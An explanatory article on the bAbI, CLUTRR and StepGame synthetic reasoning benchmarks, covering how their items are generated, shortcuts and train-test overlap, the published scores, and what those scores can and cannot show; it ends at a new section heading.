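# The synthetic reasoning benchmarks bAbI, StepGame and CLUTRR: what each tests and how to read its scores

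## What a synthetic question-answering benchmark is

A question-answering benchmark is a fixed collection of questions with known answers, which researchers use to compare systems that read text. In a synthetic benchmark, a computer program generates the items. bAbI, CLUTRR and StepGame are synthetic benchmarks that test whether a system can combine several stated facts into an answer that no single sentence states.

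Every item consists of a story made up of a few sentences of facts, a question about the story, and one correct answer. In a typical bAbI item, John is in the playground, John picks up a football, and Bob goes to the kitchen. The question is where the football is, and the answer is "playground". Finding the answer requires combining the sentence about where John is with the sentence about what he picked up. Researchers call these two sentences the supporting facts. The sentence about Bob is irrelevant to the answer.

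### Why a program writes the items

Weston, Bordes and colleagues (2015) introduced bAbI in *Towards AI-Complete Question Answering* and gave the main reasons for generating a benchmark with a program. Their program, the generator, simulates a small world much like an old text adventure game and prints what happens in it as sentences. Because the program tracks where everyone and everything is, it can compute the answer to any question it generates, so nobody has to write the answers by hand. It can also print as many training items as a researcher wants, which makes it possible to measure how many a learning method needs.

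The remaining reason is to test skills in isolation. Earlier collections, including a set of 660 stories for testing machine comprehension, often required several skills for one question, such as working out whom a pronoun refers to, making a deduction and applying common sense. When a system failed, researchers could not tell which skill it lacked. Weston and colleagues borrowed a principle from software testing and designed each of their twenty tasks to check one skill. Sinha, Sodhani and colleagues (2019) sought the same control for stories about families in *CLUTRR*, as did Shi, Zhang and Lipani (2022) for spatial descriptions in *StepGame*.

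| Benchmark | Year | Subject matter | Source of the wording | Possible answers | Longest chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bAbI | 2015 | Twenty tasks, mostly about people and objects in a simulated world | The generator, with a few synonyms for each verb | A word or a list of words, depending on the task | 3 facts |
| CLUTRR | 2019 | Family relations | 6,016 paraphrases by crowd workers, which the generator recombines | 22 kinship terms | 10 facts |
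| StepGame | 2022 | Relative positions of lettered objects | Sentence patterns by crowd workers | 9 (eight directions and "overlap") | 10 facts |

The generator builds its sentences from templates, which are sentence patterns with gaps for the names. Templates limit the range of language. For example, bAbI's whole vocabulary is about 150 words. Automatically generated labels can also be wrong, because a faulty rule or template causes errors in every item made with it. Yang, Ishay and Lee (2023), in *Coupling Large Language Models with Logic Programming for Robust and General Reasoning*, found 107 wrong labels in a sample of 1,000 StepGame items.

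### Hops, distractors and baselines

Each fact in CLUTRR or StepGame links two people or two objects, and facts that share a member form a chain. Each link the reader has to follow is one hop. If Alice is Bob's mother and Jim is Alice's father, it takes two hops to work out that Jim is Bob's grandfather. The number of facts in the chain is called k, and researchers increase it to make questions harder.

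*Writing Weights or Training Them?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) works through a StepGame item with k = 5. Three of its sentences place X to the right of T, T to the north-east of W, and I to the left of X. The question is where W is relative to I. If I is at (0, 0), then X is at (1, 0). T is one step left of X, at (0, 0), and W is one step down and one step left of T, at (−1, −1), so the answer is "lower-left". Only the signs of the two coordinates matter, and each can be negative, zero or positive, so there are nine possible answers.

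The other two sentences in the story concern C and A, which are at the far end of the chain. StepGame's generator picks the two letters in the question at random from anywhere on the chain, so the number of hops can be smaller than k. In this example, k is five but the question takes only three hops. CLUTRR asks about the two ends of the chain, so the number of hops is exactly k.

Sinha et al. and Shi et al. also add distractors, which are facts not needed for the answer. They call these noise and sort them by where they attach to the chain. In the story of Jim, Alice and Bob, a sentence about two strangers would be disconnected noise. A sentence about Bob's wife would be irrelevant noise, because it branches off the chain without helping to reach the answer. Two sentences saying that Alice has a brother Tom and that Tom is Jim's son would be supporting noise, because they form a second,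 longer route from Alice to Jim. Test items with noise make up a noise set, and items without it make up a clean set.

The usual score is accuracy, the share of items a system answers correctly, which means little without knowing what a system could score without reading the story. The chance level is the accuracy of uniform random guessing, which for StepGame's nine labels is 1/9, or 11.1%. The majority baseline is the accuracy of always giving the most frequent label. In the 200 StepGame items that Yang, Huang and colleagues used, that label is correct 38 times, so the majority baseline is 19%. They measured the same accuracy for Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model, when it had to give the label immediately, without written reasoning. Compared with the chance level alone, that score would have suggested some skill.

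### Right answers for the wrong reason

A shortcut is a regularity in a dataset that lets a model answer correctly without the reasoning an item is meant to require. In *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, Kaushik and Lipton (2018) shuffled which story went with each question in bAbI's task on the sizes of objects, so that only the question gave useful information. Their network still scored 91%, compared with 93% with the proper stories.

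A shortcut stays hidden as long as the test items share the regularity it relies on. A newer experiment, on a separate set of compass questions, exposed one. In *Can Small Language Models Be Fine-Tuned to Reliably Reason about Cardinal Directions?*, Andreakis, Blackwell and colleagues (2026) trained a one-billion-parameter model on a single template, which asks where a lake lies from someone walking along a named shore. The answer is always the direction opposite to the one in the shore's name. The model then did almost perfectly on three other templates where that rule gives the right answer. It scored 0% on two templates that ask where the sea lies from the shore of an island, where the rule gives the wrong answer.

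Leakage is overlap between a dataset's training and test items. Shi and colleagues found that 23.2% of the test items in bAbI's positional reasoning task also appear in its training set. Exact matching can miss much of this overlap, because a test puzzle can also appear in the training set with different names. When Yang, Huang and colleagues compared StepGame's training problems with their 200 test items, only one training problem was an exact duplicate, but 1,378 matched after they renamed the letters in order of appearance.

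Contamination occurs when the general text a company uses to train a language model includes benchmark items. The bAbI tasks have been free to download since 2015, so the training text of a model trained on web pages may have included test stories next to their answers. Anyone with the dataset can count leakage, but contamination is harder to rule out because outsiders rarely have the training text.

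Two further terms describe tests that block some of these routes. Systematic generalisation is success on new combinations of rules that appeared separately in training. For example, a model that has learned that a mother's father is a grandfather and that siblings share a mother might be tested on its first story that links someone to a grandfather through a sister. Length generalisation is success on chains longer than any in training, as when Shi and colleagues train on k from 1 to 5 and test on k from 6 to 10. Papers often call both systematic generalisation, but a system can pass one and fail the other. In the CLUTRR experiments, a graph network, which is a neural network that takes a diagram of linked facts as input, was nearly perfect on unseen combinations of three facts but got steadily worse as the chains grew.

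### How researchers score a system

Scores on the same benchmark can differ greatly because of how the test was run, so the first thing to check about a score is what the system had access to before the test.

Weston and colleagues intended bAbI to test methods that learn, and they warned against hand-coding solutions because a program with the rules built in would not be learning. A network starts with no knowledge of the task, trains on generated items (1,000 per task in their experiments), and then answers new items from the same generator. Its score can depend heavily on the amount of training. One 2017 network scored 99.9% on bAbI's path-finding task after 10,000 training items and 21.3% after 1,000.

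A large language model can be tested without this training. The researcher puts a few solved examples in the prompt, followed by the test question. In 2023 Yang, Ishay and Lee tested a version of GPT-3 this way and got an average of 80.3% over the twenty bAbI tasks, or 86.2% when the examples also spelled out the intermediate steps, a technique called chain-of-thought. Such a score reflects what the model learned from its general training text, including any benchmark questions that appeared in it.

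The researcher can also remove reading from the test by supplying the facts in formal form. In the CLUTRR experiments, a graph network received each family as a ready-made graph and scored 100% on clean items, while the best network that had to read the stories scored 67%. In a mixed approach, a language model turns each sentence into a formal fact such as left(A, B), which is called semantic parsing, and a logic solver then applies hand-written rules to derive the answer. This approach raised GPT-3's score on bAbI from 86.2% to 99.99%. The higher score reflects only GPT-3's reading, because people wrote the rules for reasoning.

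The form of the input still matters for recent models. *Spatial Reasoning via Modality Switching Between Language and Symbolic Representations* (2026) compares StepGame items presented as plain text, lists of relations, coordinates and grids, and finds that grids work best overall, especially on long chains.

### Four claims a high score might support

People who quote a benchmark score usually want it to show something larger. With these benchmarks there are four claims on offer, each asserting more than the one before:

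1. The system fits this generator's items.
2. It also handles new combinations of rules and longer chains.
3. It does so from varied language, including wordings it has not met.
4. It reasons well outside the benchmark.

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) gives sufficient conditions for the most modest of these. The test items must be independent of the model, they must be random draws from one source, and there must be enough of them. Leakage and contamination violate independence, but small samples are a more common problem. With accuracy p on n items, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), or about 4.6 percentage points at 30% on 100 items. GPT-3's 2023 StepGame scores came from 100 items for each chain length k. With a few examples in the prompt, it scored 25% at k = 3, 30% at k = 4 and 32% at k = 5. Given the standard errors, these differences are too small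 to show that GPT-3 handles longer chains better.

Freiesleben and Zezulka argue that using the score to support anything beyond the first claim requires further assumptions, each of which needs its own evidence. The StepGame experiments of Yang, Huang and colleagues show how much scores can differ when such claims are tested separately. They used worked solutions to train several adapters, small sets of extra weights, on the same 0.8-billion-parameter model. The best adapter scored 98.8% on items like those in training. An adapter trained only on levels 1 to 5 scored 42% on levels 6 to 10, while one trained on all levels scored 93%. Another, trained without 46 of the 196 templates, scored 82% on items that contained them, while one trained on every template scored 95%. New wording therefore lowered scores less than higher levels did, although the higher levels combine longer stories with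 longer chains and each adapter comes from a single training run.

For the fourth claim, training made performance worse instead of transferring. Before training, a patched version of the model could tell which of two points on a map was closer to a third with 94% accuracy. After training on StepGame and a related task about directions, the adapters scored between 0% and 2%. They treated the distance question as a StepGame item and answered with a direction such as "upper-right" instead of choosing B or C.

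That is one very small model, and larger ones may well keep their other skills. But doubts about inferring a general ability from a benchmark score apply across the field. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, more than half of which used a contested definition of what they were meant to measure, or gave none. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), a study of 56 benchmarks, found cases where scores agreed more closely between tests with a similar format than between tests of the same concept. If that holds for spatial reasoning, a high StepGame score could predict success on another multiple-choice quiz better than it predicts success at giving directions.

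Weston and colleagues cautioned that a system that solves all their tasks is not necessarily close to full reasoning. They wrote that a system that fails any one of them, however, will probably also fail real tasks that need the same kind of reasoning.

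## bAbI: twenty tasks generated from a simulated world

Weston and colleagues wanted each bAbI task to work like a "leaf" test in software, which checks one function of a program so that a failure points to the faulty part. They wanted the tasks to be as independent of each other as possible, and success or failure on any one to "unequivocally provide feedback" on what a system can do. They expected later tests to combine several skills.

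### The simulated world

The generator starts from a list of places, objects and people. *Balancing Synthetic Data and Replay for Enhancing Task-Specific Capabilities* (Spiegelhalter, Franke and Hutter, 2025) reprints the list that eleven of the twenty tasks share. The list has six places (bedroom, kitchen, garden, hallway, bathroom, office), three objects to carry (apple, football, milk) and four people (John, Mary, Sandra, Daniel). Weston and colleagues describe the same numbers as typical of a bAbI task.

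The program records the state of every entity, including where each person or object is, what each person carries, and properties such as size and colour. People can also be hungry, thirsty or tired, and places have neighbours in directions such as north and east.

Characters in the simulated world act through ten commands, including *go*, *get*, *drop* and *give*. The program allows only commands that make sense at that moment, so a character cannot pick up what someone else is holding, drop what they do not have, or walk to a place that is not next to their own. At each step, a character either follows a rule, such as looking for food when hungry, or carries out a random allowed command. Most tasks need only some of these commands. For example, task 1 uses *go*, and task 2 uses *go*, *get* and *drop*.

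This produces a log of commands, which the program turns into English by choosing among a few synonyms for each verb. For *get* it prints "picked up", "got", "grabbed" or "took", and for *drop* it prints "dropped", "left", "discarded" or "put down". For some tasks it also replaces a name with a pronoun or adds a time expression.

Suppose the log is: Priya go kitchen, Tom go hallway, Priya get milk, Priya go garden, Tom go kitchen. The program might print this story:

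1. Priya went to the kitchen.
2. Tom moved to the hallway.
3. Priya grabbed the milk.
4. Priya travelled to the garden.
5. Tom went back to the kitchen.

The question is where the milk is. The program looks up the milk in its record of the world, finds that Priya has it and is in the garden, and stores "garden" as the answer, with sentences 3 and 4 as the supporting facts. A reader has to find who took the milk and where that person went last, then apply the unstated rule that a carried object moves with its carrier. The wrong answer "kitchen" is tempting because Priya found the milk there and it is the last place named in the story. If Priya then dropped the milk and left for the office, the answer would still be "garden".

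According to *bAbI tasks*, the public repository of the code, the program tracks both the state of the world and what someone who has read the story so far can know. For example, the list of entities puts the milk in the kitchen before anyone moves, but a reader learns this only when Priya, who is in the kitchen, picks it up. The program notes which sentence supplied each piece of knowledge and uses these notes to identify the supporting facts. The public code is a rewrite of the program behind the released dataset, so it cannot reproduce the 2015 items exactly, although its developers report very similar scores.

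### The twenty tasks

| Group | Task | Skill the task should probe | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chaining facts | 1. Single supporting fact | Finding the one relevant sentence | A place |
| | 2. Two supporting facts | Combining who has an object with where that person is | A place |
| | 3. Three supporting facts | Reconstructing where an object was earlier | A place |
| Argument order | 4. Two-argument relations | Telling "A is north of B" from "B is north of A" | A place |
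| | 5. Three-argument relations | Telling giver, receiver and gift apart | A person or object |
| Yes/no, counting and lists | 6. Yes/no questions | Confirming or denying a single fact | Yes or no |
| | 7. Counting | Keeping count of what a person holds | A number word |
| | 8. Lists and sets | Naming everything a person holds | A list of objects |
| Negation and uncertainty | 9. Simple negation | Understanding "is no longer in" | Yes or no |
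| | 10. Indefinite knowledge | Understanding "is either in … or in …" | Yes, no or maybe |
| Coreference (who a pronoun stands for) | 11. Basic coreference | Linking "he" or "she" to the person just named | A place |
| | 12. Conjunction | Applying one sentence to two people | A place |
| | 13. Compound coreference | Linking "they" to two people | A place |
| Time | 14. Time reasoning | Ordering events by phrases such as "yesterday" | A place |
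| Deduction and induction | 15. Basic deduction | Applying a rule about a species to one animal | An animal |
| | 16. Basic induction | Inferring an animal's colour from others of its species | A colour |
| Space and size | 17. Positional reasoning | Relating two shapes through a third | Yes or no |
| | 18. Size reasoning | Comparing two objects through others | Yes or no |
| | 19. Path finding | Finding the way between two places | Two directions |
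| Motives | 20. Agent's motivations | Linking a state such as hunger to an action | A place or a state |

The tasks differ in story length as well as in the skill each is named for. In *Dyna-bAbI*, Tamari, Richardson and colleagues (2021) counted an average of 6 sentences per story in task 1, 15.5 in task 2 and 51.9 in task 3. A system that does well on task 1, which requires one supporting fact, and badly on task 3, which requires three, has also had to search more than eight times as much text in task 3.

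*Reasoning in Vector Space* (Lee, He and colleagues, 2015) analyzes the logic of each task and finds that most of them reduce to chains of a single relation, in which one thing belongs to another. For example, if the football belongs to Mary and Mary belongs to the garden, then the football belongs to the garden. The same kind of chain handles the animals' fears and the sizes of objects. Positional reasoning and path finding do not fit this pattern because they involve two independent relations, one for each axis. Task 4 also uses compass directions, but it never mixes north–south with east–west in one story.

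Here is a path-finding story with five statements, the usual number in the released data:

1. The bakery is east of the station.
2. The school is west of the museum.
3. The museum is south of the station.
4. The park is west of the school.
5. The harbour is east of the bakery.

The question asked is how to go from the museum to the bakery. The museum is south of the station (sentence 3), so the first step is north. The bakery is east of the station (sentence 1), so the second step is east, and the answer is "north, east". With the museum at (0, 0), the station is at (0, 1) and the bakery at (1, 1).

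The word "north" does not appear in the story, so a system cannot copy the answer as it could copy "garden". It has to reverse a stated relation and find the station, which the question does not mention. Two sentences are about the museum. A reader who follows sentence 2 reaches the school and then the park, and has to go back.

### The 2015 test

For each task, Weston and colleagues used 1,000 questions for training and 1,000 for testing, and they counted a task as passed at 95% accuracy or more. They say that both the pass mark and the number of training questions are arbitrary. With 1,000 test questions, the standard error at 95% is about 0.7 percentage points, so a system that scores 94% may be no worse than one that scores 95%.

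Systems also differed in their training data. Under weak supervision, a system gets the stories, questions and answers. Under strong supervision, it also gets the supporting facts for each training question, but not for the test questions. These labels identify the sentences needed to answer a question, and ordinary text rarely includes them. Weston and colleagues therefore treat strongly supervised scores as upper bounds on what the same kind of model could score with weak supervision.

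They compared five main methods:

- The N-gram classifier takes all sentences that share a word with the question and predicts the answer from the short word sequences in them.
- The LSTM (long short-term memory network) is a neural network that reads the story in order and outputs an answer when it reaches the question.
- The structured SVM (support vector machine) is an older statistical method that ranks sets of supporting facts by hand-built features. It relies on ready-made English tools that resolve pronouns and mark who did what to whom.
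- The Memory Network is a neural network that stores each sentence separately and picks out the ones that best match the question.
- The extended Memory Network adds a variable number of picks, three-word sequences and a nonlinear matching function.

| Method | Training information | Mean accuracy | Tasks passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| N-gram classifier | Answers | 34% | 0 |
| LSTM | Answers | 49% | 0 |
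| Structured SVM | Answers, supporting facts, external English tools | 79% | 11 |
| Memory Network | Answers, supporting facts | 75% | 7 |
| Extended Memory Network | Answers, supporting facts | 93% | 16 |

The gap between 49% and 93% therefore reflects extra information as well as a better architecture. Weston and colleagues also released the tasks in Hindi and in shuffled English that people cannot read, to expose reliance on outside resources. A method that learns only from the training items should do about equally well on all three versions, while a method with built-in English tools probably would not.

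The extended Memory Network failed four tasks: counting (85%), lists (91%), positional reasoning (65%) and path finding (36%). It passed lists when trained on 5,000 examples and counting when trained on 10,000, but still failed the other two at 10,000. When Weston and colleagues trained one such network on all twenty tasks together, its mean accuracy was 92%, only slightly below the result of training on each task separately.

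### Where the errors came from

The original Memory Network answers in three moves. It picks the stored sentence that best matches the question, then the sentence that best matches the question and the first pick together, and finally the word that best matches all of these. To score a match between two texts x and y it computes

s(x, y) = Φ(x)ᵀ Uᵀ U Φ(y),

where Φ counts the words in a text and U is a learned matrix that turns the counts into a vector. Because Φ only counts words, their order has no effect. This kind of representation is called a bag of words.

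Task 4 depends on word order, which this representation ignores. "What is north of the bedroom?" and "What is the bedroom north of?" contain the same six words, so they get the same vector even though their answers differ. The original network scored 71%. The version that counts three-word sequences can tell the questions apart, since "north of the" occurs only in the first and "the bedroom north" only in the second, and it scored 100%. The same change raised the score on basic deduction from 73% to 100%, because that task also has sentences that differ only in word order, such as "cats are afraid of dogs" and "dogs are afraid of cats".

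Weston and colleagues did not expect the original network to fail on yes/no questions. It scored 100% on questions like "Where is John?" but 47%, no better than chance, on questions like "Is John in the playground?" It failed because its score is additive. The network adds up the vectors of the question and the supporting facts before comparing them with an answer, so the score for "yes" minus the score for "no" has the form a(q) + b(f), where q is the place in the question and f is the place in the supporting fact.

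Take two places, K and G. The model must answer "yes" when the places match, so a(K) + b(K) > 0 and a(G) + b(G) > 0. It must answer "no" when they differ, so a(K) + b(G) < 0 and a(G) + b(K) < 0. Adding the first two inequalities gives a(K) + a(G) + b(K) + b(G) > 0, but adding the last two gives the same sum < 0. No values of a and b can satisfy all four conditions, however long the model is trained. Using three-word sequences barely helped (53%), while a nonlinear matching function raised the score to 100%.

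Other failures came from fixed limits in the design. The original network always picks two facts, and it scored 20% on questions that need three. It scored 100% once it could keep picking facts until it predicted a stop signal.

None of these changes was enough for positional reasoning or path finding. Weston and colleagues attribute the failures to the lack of a general search procedure. A Memory Network takes the best-looking sentence at each step and never returns to an earlier choice, so it can't correct a wrong turn towards the school in the museum story. The structured SVM compares whole combinations of up to three facts, and its 49% on path finding was the best score among the 2015 baselines. Lee and colleagues suspect a different cause, the two independent relations in these tasks. They wrote a program that represents each place as a vector and each direction as a matrix, with the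 matrix for north as the inverse of the one for south. In the museum story, it would look for the product of two direction matrices that turns the museum's vector into the bakery's. The program scored 100% on both tasks, but people had programmed its reasoning steps, so the result shows what the tasks require but not whether a network can learn it.

The failure at 10,000 examples also turned out to be specific to the methods. *Towards Neural Network-based Reasoning* (2015) tested another network, the Neural Reasoner, on these two tasks with 1,000 and with 10,000 training examples, using the same test set. According to *Basic Reasoning with Tensor Product Representations* (2016), its accuracy with the larger training set rose from 66.4% to 97.9% on positional reasoning and from 17.3% to 87.0% on path finding. In 2023, Yang and colleagues cited networks that scored close to 100% over all twenty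 tasks after training on 10,000 examples of each.

A suitable representation can greatly reduce the training data a system needs. Searle and Bingham-Walker (2015), in *Dynamic Adaptive Network Intelligence*, stored each path-finding story as a graph of places and took the answer from the route between them. Their system made no errors after training on three stories, or 18 sentences. They gave it a short list of grammatical words such as "of" and "the" and built in the route search, in effect the component that Weston and colleagues had found missing.

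### What a failed task shows

Weston and colleagues infer that a system that fails a task will also fail real tasks of the same kind. This inference is sound only if lacking the named skill is the only possible cause of failure. But to pass a task, a system must also read the sentences correctly, cope with the length of the story, give its answer in the expected form and have had enough training. A failure shows that the system lacked the skill or missed at least one of these other requirements, but not which.

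A system can fail a bAbI task because of the answer format, however well it reasons. The clearest example is in the 2015 results, where the original Memory Network scored 0% on path finding because every answer is two words long and it could output only one. Answer formats also cause problems for language models. In *Selection-Inference* (2022), a language model answered bAbI questions in full sentences such as "emily is afraid of mice", so the experimenters took the last word as its answer. But "mice" would still not match the label "mouse" exactly. Lee and colleagues list other conventions that a system has to learn from the examples, such as writing counts as number words and listing objects in the order the person acquired them.

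Some tasks also depend on others, so they do not test one skill in isolation. The negation questions, for example, require yes/no answers, as Weston and colleagues acknowledge. The original Memory Network scored 65% on the negation task, then 100% with the same nonlinear function that fixed its performance on the plain yes/no questions. Someone who saw only the 65% might have concluded that the network could not handle negation.

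Tamari and colleagues found the same problem in T5, a language model they had trained on a more varied set of bAbI stories. They took 446 questions of the form "Is this person in this place?" whose answer was "yes" and rephrased each as "Where is this person?" T5 answered 354 of the "where" versions correctly but only 213 of the yes/no versions. In 145 cases it named the right place but got the yes/no version wrong. It often wrongly answered "maybe" because the story contained an "either … or" sentence about the person, a pattern common in its training data.

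A system can also fail a task because of how it learns. In *Question Answering with LLMs and Learning from Answer Sets*, Borroto, Gallagher and colleagues (2025) used a language model to translate stories into logical facts and a second program to find rules that explain the training answers. The system learned path finding perfectly, but it could not learn tasks 2, 3 and 5, which look easier, because there were too many candidate rules to search. The extended Memory Network had scored between 98% and 100% on those three tasks. A failure therefore does not always reveal a missing skill, since a task's difficulty depends partly on the method.

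A few labels are wrong or ambiguous. Lee and colleagues found two stories in task 5's test set whose answers are wrong because they do not reflect the latest handover of an object. They also found ambiguous items in task 16. In one story, two lions are green and a third is yellow, and the question is the colour of a fourth. The label is "green", the majority colour, but a reader who goes by the most recent evidence would say "yellow". These errors lowered their program's scores on the two tasks by only 0.2 and 0.5 percentage points, far too little to explain any of the large failures of 2015.

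A single failure is therefore weak evidence about a particular skill, but comparing tasks can give strong evidence. Tasks 1 and 6 have nearly identical stories and differ mainly in the form of the answer, so the drop from 100% to 47% locates the fault there. Changing one component and testing again, as Weston and colleagues did with three-word sequences, gives even stronger evidence. The software analogy holds in this sense, since programmers also find bugs by seeing which tests fail together and which pass after a repair.

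High scores need the same scrutiny. In task 20, each motive goes with one fixed destination. A tired person goes to the bedroom and a bored one to the garden, so a system can pass by memorising a few pairs. The N-gram classifier scored 76% on this task, its highest score on any task. Spiegelhalter and colleagues left the task out of their training data because memorising the pairs did not help a language model with new ones. A system that passes several tasks separately may also fail when they are combined. Tamari and colleagues trained T5 on twelve tasks, and it scored 99.5% on the original test items but only 67.4% on new items that combined elements of those tasks, such as pronouns in stories about carried objects.

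They also checked whether bAbI scores predict performance on ordinary text by comparing how twenty models rank on bAbI and on SQuAD, a large set of reading questions that people wrote about real passages. For the seven original tasks they examined, the correlation was between −0.4 and 0.08, partly because most of the models scored close to 100% on bAbI, so their scores differed too little to rank them well. On new items that mixed the ingredients of those seven tasks, the correlation was 0.92.

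## Near-perfect scores on bAbI and what explains them

The scores close to 100% came from a series of networks published between 2015 and 2020. Sukhbaatar, Szlam and colleagues started the series with *End-To-End Memory Networks* (2015), which redesigned the Memory Network to learn from stories, questions and answers without labels for the supporting facts. A survey, *Recent Trends in Deep Learning Based Natural Language Processing* (2017), lists the redesigned network's mean accuracy on bAbI as 88.4%, against 93.3% for the extended Memory Network, which was trained with those labels.

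The Differentiable Neural Computer (2016) reads from and writes to a separate memory while it works through a story. *Query-Reduction Networks for Question Answering* (Seo, Min and colleagues, 2016) introduced QRN, which averaged 99.7% on bAbI. The Recurrent Entity Network (2017), or EntNet, keeps a fixed set of memory slots and updates them after every sentence, so that a slot can follow one person or object. *Question Dependent Recurrent Entity Network for Question Answering* (2017) reports competitive results on bAbI. Self-attentive Associative Memory (2020), or STM, keeps one memory for the items in a story and another for the relations between them, and averaged 99.85%.

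These figures are not strictly comparable, because the training data and protocol changed between results. A near-perfect score can also be the best of several attempts. When Tamari and colleagues retrained EntNet and STM, for example, they ran each network ten times and kept the best run, as EntNet's developers had done.

### How a network answers a two-fact question

*Ask Me Even More* (2017) sets out the steps of an End-to-End Memory Network. The network turns each sentence i into two lists of numbers, a vector mᵢ for matching and a vector cᵢ for content, and it turns the question into a vector u. It then computes

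pᵢ = softmax(u · mᵢ),  o = Σ pᵢcᵢ,  u′ = u + o.

The product u · mᵢ is a matching score for sentence i. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and o is the weighted average of the content vectors. The sum u′ replaces u for another pass over the same sentences. After the last pass, the network compares the sum with every possible answer word and picks the best match.

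In the story, Priya goes to the kitchen (sentence 1), grabs the milk (3) and travels to the garden (4), while Tom walks about in sentences 2 and 5. The question is where the milk is. The matching scores on the first pass might be 0, 0, 4, 0 and 0, since only sentence 3 mentions milk. Softmax gives sentence 3 a weight of 93%, so o is close to that sentence's content vector. If training has made this vector represent Priya, u′ now represents both the milk and Priya. On the second pass the scores might be 2, 0, 1, 5 and 0, which puts 92% of the weight on sentence 4, whose content vector leads to the answer "garden". Sentence 1 is also about Priya, so the vectors must include some information about each sentence's position for sentence 4 to score higher.

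The original Memory Network picked one sentence at each step, and its developers had to label the correct picks for training. Here every sentence gets some weight, so a training program can learn from the answers alone by tracing an error in the final answer back through the weights and adjusting all the vectors slightly.

QRN processes the same story in one pass from beginning to end. Seo and colleagues describe each sentence as a trigger that can change the question into a more informed one. After sentence 3, "Where is the milk?" in effect becomes "Where is Priya?", which sentence 4 answers.

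### Ten times the training data

QRN's 99.7% depends on how much training data it had. bAbI's training data comes in two sizes, 1,000 and 10,000 examples per task, and Yang and colleagues report QRN's score on every task for both. With 10,000 examples, it passes all twenty tasks at the 95% mark, and its lowest score is 95.9%, on positional reasoning. With 1,000, its mean is 90.1% and it passes thirteen tasks.

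Three tasks account for about 84% of the points lost with the smaller set. Basic induction falls from 100% to 47.0%, positional reasoning from 95.9% to 65.6%, and path finding from 99.9% to 21.3%. The other seventeen tasks still average 98.1%. So "bAbI is solved" was a fair summary for most of the tasks at either size, but for a few it was true only of networks trained on many examples. In 2017, *Question Dependent Recurrent Entity Network for Question Answering* still called the 1,000-example setting without supporting facts an open research problem.

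Path finding requires only one short procedure, and Searle and Bingham-Walker's system, which had that procedure built in, needed only three stories. Needing more examples is not a flaw in itself, since people need practice too, but a network that needs thousands may be learning something other than the procedure. Several groups have investigated what that might be.

### Hiding the question or the story

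Kaushik and Lipton took a descendant of the End-to-End Memory Network, the Key-Value Memory Network, and trained it on damaged versions of all twenty tasks. In the story-only version, each story keeps its answer but gets a random question. In the question-only version, which gave the 91% on size reasoning, the story is random instead. Whatever accuracy remains must come from the undamaged half. These are some of their results:

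| Task | Both halves | Question only | Story only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Single supporting fact | 100% | 18% | 53% |
| 2. Two supporting facts | 100% | 17% | 86% |
| 3. Three supporting facts | 39% | 22% | 60% |
| 6. Yes/no questions | 100% | 50% | 48% |
| 7. Counting | 94% | 48% | 85% |
| 13. Compound coreference | 94% | 18% | 94% |
| 16. Basic induction | 48% | 26% | 47% |
| 18. Size reasoning | 93% | 91% | 53% |
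| 19. Path finding | 30% | 10% | 21% |
| 20. Agent's motivations | 100% | 70% | 100% |

Task 6 requires both the story and the question, as a sound task should, since a system given only one of them scores at chance. On fourteen of the twenty tasks, though, a system given only the story scores 50% or more. On compound coreference and motivations it scores as well as a system given both, so a high score on those two tasks is no evidence that a system connects the question with the story.

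The 86% on task 2 is less of a problem than it looks, because a network can reach that score without seeing the question and still combine two facts for every answer. In the story about Priya, the milk is the only object, so anyone who knows that the task always asks for the place of an object can work out the question from the story. They still have to find out who took the milk and where that person went. The result does show that the network did not have to pick the right object from among several, at least in most of the stories. Kaushik and Lipton do not say why the story is enough, and stories with a single object are only the most likely reason.

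Kaushik and Lipton's comparison also suffers from a weak network. They list three supporting facts and basic induction among the tasks where the story alone matches the full data. But their network scored only 39% and 48% on those tasks with the full data, and QRN later reached 100% on both. On three supporting facts (task 3), their network even did better with the wrong question than with the right one, which reflects its trouble with stories of fifty sentences more than the task itself. With only 1,000 examples, QRN also stopped at 47% on induction, which is at least suggestive because Kaushik and Lipton's network got the same score without information about which animal the question was about.

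Path finding does well on this test, though it has a different weakness. There are twelve possible two-step routes, so blind guessing scores about 8%, and a model given only the story or only the question does not score much higher.

### Why path finding repeats itself

Shi and colleagues measured the overlap between training and test items in bAbI's two spatial tasks. For positional reasoning, they compared whole items and found that 23.2% of test items also occur in the training set. For path finding, they compared only the core of each item, which is the question and the two facts on the route needed to answer it, and found that 80.2% of test cores also occur in the training set. Two stories with the same core can still differ in their other three sentences, so a network cannot simply look up the whole story.

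The size of the overlap roughly follows from how the released path-finding stories are built. They use the six places of the simulated world and one sentence pattern, "X is north of Y", with any of the four directions.

- A question needs a start, a middle and an end, which gives 6 × 5 × 4 = 120 ordered choices of places.
- The first step can go in four directions and the second in three, since it never turns straight back. That gives 12 routes.
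- The generator can state each of the two facts from either side ("the office is north of the garden" or "the garden is south of the office"), which gives 4 phrasings.

The product is 5,760 distinct cores. If the generator draws 10,000 training items at random and all cores are equally likely, the chance that it misses a given core is (1 − 1/5,760)^10,000, or about 0.18, so the training set covers about 82% of the cores. This estimate ignores the order of the two sentences, and counting that order would double the number of cores and lower the coverage to 58%. Still, 82% is so close to the measured 80.2% that random draws from a small set of cores can explain the overlap without any special mistake. In a copy of the code in *bAbI tasks*, the main script writes items in a loop and never compares a new item with earlier ones.

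A system that remembered every core it had seen and guessed among the twelve routes for the rest would score about 84% with 10,000 training items. With 1,000 items, which cover only 16% of the cores, it would score about 23%. QRN's 21.3% with 1,000 examples is close to that, though this may be a coincidence. Its 99.9% with 10,000 examples is far above 84%, so this kind of memorization can explain only part of the score.

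Shi and colleagues conclude that near-perfect scores on path finding and positional reasoning come from flaws in the dataset and not from any ability to infer, but their own results do not support so strong a claim. When they retrained STM on path finding with 10,000 examples, it scored 99.98%, so it made almost no errors even on the fifth of test items whose cores were not in the training data. The overlap between training and test data was also not enough to produce a high score, since a Recurrent Relational Network trained on the same data scored 49.8%. The overlap explains even less of the scores on positional reasoning. Memorizing the 23.2% of test items whose cores also appear in training and guessing the rest would give about 62%, while the networks in their comparison scored between 97% and 99.9%.

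The overlap does make the test a poor measure of route-finding. The new fifth of the test set consists of the same six places in arrangements that the training set happened to miss. Success on it shows only that a network can fill gaps in a small table with most entries present.

### A single step, with familiar names

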